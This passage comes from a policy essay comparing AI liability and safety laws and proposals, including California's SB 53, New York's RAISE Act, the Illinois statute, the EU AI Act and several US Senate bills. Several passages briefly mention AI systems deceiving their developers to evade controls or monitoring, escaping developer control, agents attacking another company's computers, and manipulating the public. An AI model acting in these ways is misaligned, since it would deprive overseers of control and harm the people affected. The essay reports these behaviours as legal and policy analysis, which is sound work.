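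Transluce itself says this is not employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

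None of these assessors can stop a training run or prevent a release. A plaintiff could still use their published warnings to argue in court that a company knew about a danger and ignored it, which gives the company another reason to redact them. A law could give evaluators access that the company can't withdraw, and require the company to answer their findings before going ahead with training or release.

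### Agreements to slow down

According to Apollo Research, leaders of frontier AI companies called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development, with evaluators inside the companies as the first step. Amodei wrote that these evaluators would be the key to verifying any commitments about pace. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

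Cotra worries that it is too early to discuss verification. Outsiders could confirm that a company had paused a training run, but without agreed ways to measure the danger, they could not confirm that it was safe to resume.

OpenAI has since released data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Mowshowitz called the release an excellent sign. Such figures can help outsiders follow how fast models are improving, but they don't show whether a model is safe.

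An agreement to slow down could keep each company from losing customers to a competitor that went ahead. But OpenAI and Anthropic can't make each other sign one, and it would not bind companies that didn't sign. Those that signed could write penalties into the contract, or each deposit a bond that it would lose for breaking the agreement. They would still need an independent judge of whether anyone had broken it, and possibly an exemption from competition law, which Weil thinks may be justified to slow a race between developers.

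## Which of these harms do present laws cover?

Some rules that apply before harm occurs are already law. California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes on frontier AI, and the European Union has an AI Act and a revised law on defective products. The three American statutes cover only sudden disasters. The EU's AI Act also covers manipulation of the public and, more loosely, concentration of power, but it gives victims no right to compensation.

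### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, counts only incidents in which a model does one of three things:

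- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- escapes the control of its developer or user

The law applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But the law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models, and no official can refuse permission for a release. Each developer also writes its own framework, so it can leave out any strict commitment it might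 break.

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, and only developers above the revenue line face a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under the statute itself. The legislature wanted to spare companies behind the frontier, but smaller companies are also the least able to pay damages.

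New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. After amendments, it has largely the same scope and core requirements as SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as New York and California, according to a comparison by KPMG (2026).

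Illinois's law also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is the first to require independent safety audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years, which could help people whose injuries appear late. Illinois and New York both require incident reports within 72 hours (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

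### What the thresholds leave out

The chatbot in the earlier example causes 3,000 mental breakdowns a year. Under SB 53 these would not be a catastrophe even if there were 30,000, because each breakdown is a separate incident.

Manipulation of the public also falls outside SB 53's definition, because changing the result of an election kills nobody and damages no property. A huge AI-run scam could count as theft, but only if it took more than $1 billion in one incident. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so it does not cover much of what people fear about officials using AI to gain power.

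These limits don't make smaller harms legal. SB 53 leaves victims' other rights intact, and many precautions against a disaster also prevent smaller accidents. The two thresholds are roughly consistent, since $1 billion is the official value of about 70 American lives. A company also knows which dangers to look for when the definition is narrow, whereas a duty to prevent all harm to society would be hard to apply.

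The list of incidents that developers must report is harder to defend. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. If a spy steals a model or the developer loses control of one, the developer has to report it only once the incident leads to death or bodily injury, when it may be too late for the state to help.

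Developers must report one kind of near miss even if no one is injured. This is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify probably depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI in this way, since attacking another company's computers is not enough.

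### A penalty worth 13 minutes of revenue

At its third-quarter pace, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. If releasing a model a week early raised that week's revenue by 1%, OpenAI would gain about $7.7 million. In the earlier example, only a fine of more than $200 million would deter the developer from skipping a $100 million test, but California caps the fine at $1 million.

SB 53 caps the penalty for each violation at $1 million, though a single episode might involve several violations, and a lawsuit by the attorney general also damages a company's reputation. The law protects employees who report dangers from catastrophic risk, which makes breaches harder to hide but doesn't raise the cap.

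The penalty of up to $1 million is for failing to publish or report something, making a misleading statement, or breaking the company's own framework. Schwarcz and Wolff describe it as the limit on penalties for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, which could suggest that a developer would owe only $1 million for the harm itself. But the victims could still sue for damages.

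Schwarcz and Wolff approve of California's approach, which puts less emphasis on liability than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. They prefer compulsory reporting because it would produce the data on accidents and safeguards that insurers and regulators lack. They argue that compulsory reporting of cyberattacks could have started 20 years earlier if regulators hadn't relied on the private sector to collect the information. This is a good argument for reporting, but it also supports a higher penalty, because the companies with the worst incidents have the most to gain from hiding them.

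Politics partly explains the low cap. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that match what the industry already does became law.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers a much wider range of harm. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could significantly affect the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition has no minimum number of deaths, and the damage need not come from a single incident.

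The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

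For a company with turnover of $40 billion, a 3% fine is $1.2 billion, 1,200 times California's cap. That would deter a developer from skipping a $100 million test, but not from releasing a model early if it expected to gain $10 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. It is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories must assess four risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes using persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations.

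The code also lists risks for developers to consider, including those to public mental health and democratic processes and those from concentration of power. This is weaker than the duty to assess manipulation, because a developer can conclude that its model doesn't pose one of these risks. Companies also have a reason not to find that their own success concentrates power. The Act doesn't cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a head of state's army of obedient AI systems.

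The Act also bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's decisions in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. National authorities enforce the ban, with fines of up to 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. The ban might not cover a chatbot that wins votes with one-sided but true statements, and a regulator would have to decide whether changing someone's vote does them significant harm.

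### What Europeans can sue for

The revised Product Liability Directive lets individuals claim compensation in national courts but doesn't require companies to test anything. It covers software, including AI, that a company puts on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless.

The directive recognises:

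- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

Bad financial advice from a chatbot, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give anyone a claim under the directive. Companies can't claim under it at all. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, an injured patient could sue, but the hospital would need another law to recover its costs.

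A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link, but the victim still has to show that the defect or link is likely. If there is only a 23% chance that a chatbot caused someone's breakdown, this would not help them. In many countries, a developer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. This defence could be important for frontier models, whose dangers even experts struggle to find.

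The directive sets no maximum on damages. Its predecessor let countries cap a producer's total liability for identical defective products at no less than €70 million. Removing that option helps injured people only if the producer can pay more than the cap would have allowed.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier as well. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume in some cases that a company's carelessness had caused what its AI did or failed to do. It would have covered any loss that national law already recognised, which could include financial loss and discrimination. Businesses as well as individuals could have brought claims. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

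People can still bring those claims under national law, but without the extra help. Losing that help matters most to the customer who got bad financial advice and the hospital with a large repair bill, and less for harms that nobody can claim for. Even with the help, Maria, the voter in the earlier example, would have had to find a national law that treated a lost election as her own injury. Many chatbots would not have counted as high-risk, so the disclosure rule might not have applied to them.

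### Rules before release in the United States

Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Legal experts told her that current cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak, and few precedents show whether the developer or the user should pay for what an AI agent does. Like Weil, the administration puts liability first, but without the near-miss penalties and compulsory insurance that Weil wants to add.

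In September 2026, leading senators from both parties were discussing a federal duty of care. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reports that the plan would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. This resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal for outside experts with legal powers. The senators also discussed letting federal courts decide whether the government could block a release.

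Supporters of the proposal, including the Republican Senate leader John Thune, said Congress could deal with the most serious threats without losing the AI race. President Trump said the government already had adequate powers. The proposal would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. That would have spared developers from following several sets of rules, but a vague federal duty could have replaced the specific audits that Illinois requires.

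The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any new law would also have to survive a presidential veto. Londono welcomes this as a reason for Congress to choose lighter rules that don't sacrifice innovation. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

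Anthropic has drafted a bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), independent evaluators who found that a model could cause a catastrophe would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge to block the release. The bill's thresholds are close to California's, and it covers only catastrophes caused by biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

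Requiring a judge's approval makes it harder for officials to block a company's model for political reasons. But the judge would need convincing evidence of the danger, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. The developer could also pay its evaluators, as long as this didn't affect their independence. TechSpot objects that the draft seems to treat 49 deaths and $999 million of damage as acceptable. The objection is unfair if other laws still apply to smaller disasters, but near the threshold, a small difference in the estimated harm could decide whether the draft applies.

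Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have a bill that defines harm much more broadly. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that it would create a federal programme to test advanced AI for risks including loss of control and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Of the American proposals here, it comes closest to covering concentration of power, but its harms are also the hardest to test for, since an evaluator can't observe a model eroding a labor market before anyone uses it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in mid-September the two senators were pressing for a vote.

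### Proposals to make suing easier

Hawley has also introduced a bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable when AI agents hack computers. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported its introduction on 1 October. The plan Hawley had announced two days earlier would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Supporters argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

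The law professor Paul Ohm told Hawley's subcommittee that existing tort and consumer protection law could already apply to AI. But he said some criminal laws require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human offenders. A recklessness standard would avoid that problem, though recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. Ohm urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability. Other Republicans on the subcommittee put more weight on staying ahead of China.

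On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of her CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, Senator Maria Cantwell presented a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Trahan had already worked with the Republican Jay Obernolte on a June discussion draft that would regulate frontier models directly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws.

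Another proposed Senate bill would let people sue developers for financial harm, damage to reputation and psychological anguish as well as physical injury, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. The customer whom an AI sales agent defrauds has no negligence claim under present law, so this bill would help them.

The Future of Life Institute published its model bill in July as a template for legislators. The bill applies strict liability to catastrophes, but it counts harm over any 12-month period as well as in a single event. The threshold is 500 serious injuries, so the 3,000 breakdowns linked to the chatbot could qualify if they count as serious injuries. Each victim would still have to prove that the chatbot caused their breakdown.

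The institute argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the company holds the evidence, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses. Its bill would cancel such contracts, forbid forced arbitration and allow class actions. If several frontier developers contributed to a catastrophe, victims could collect the full amount from any of them. A developer that published a model for anyone to download would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

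The general objections to strict liability apply here too, and the threshold adds another, because two nearly identical accidents could cost the developer very different amounts. If a failure does $990 million of property damage, the victims may have to prove negligence, but if it does $1 billion, the developer is liable however careful it was.

The table compares the laws with the proposals whose coverage is clear. "Covered" means that a duty or a claim applies, whether or not it would prevent the harm.

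| Law or proposal | Catastrophe | Slow, diffuse harm | Damage to public knowledge | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Covered above the thresholds | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Covered | Partly covered, for example through public mental health | Covered for harmful manipulation | Developers should consider it; military systems exempt |
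| EU Product Liability Directive | Covered for individuals' injuries, property and data | Covered only if a victim can link an injury to a defect | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Covered for hacking | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Covered by testing | Covered for labor markets | Not named | Covered for civil liberties and competition |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Covered above the thresholds | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
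| Future of Life Institute model bill | Covered above the thresholds | Covered if enough harm occurs within 12 months | Not covered | Not covered |
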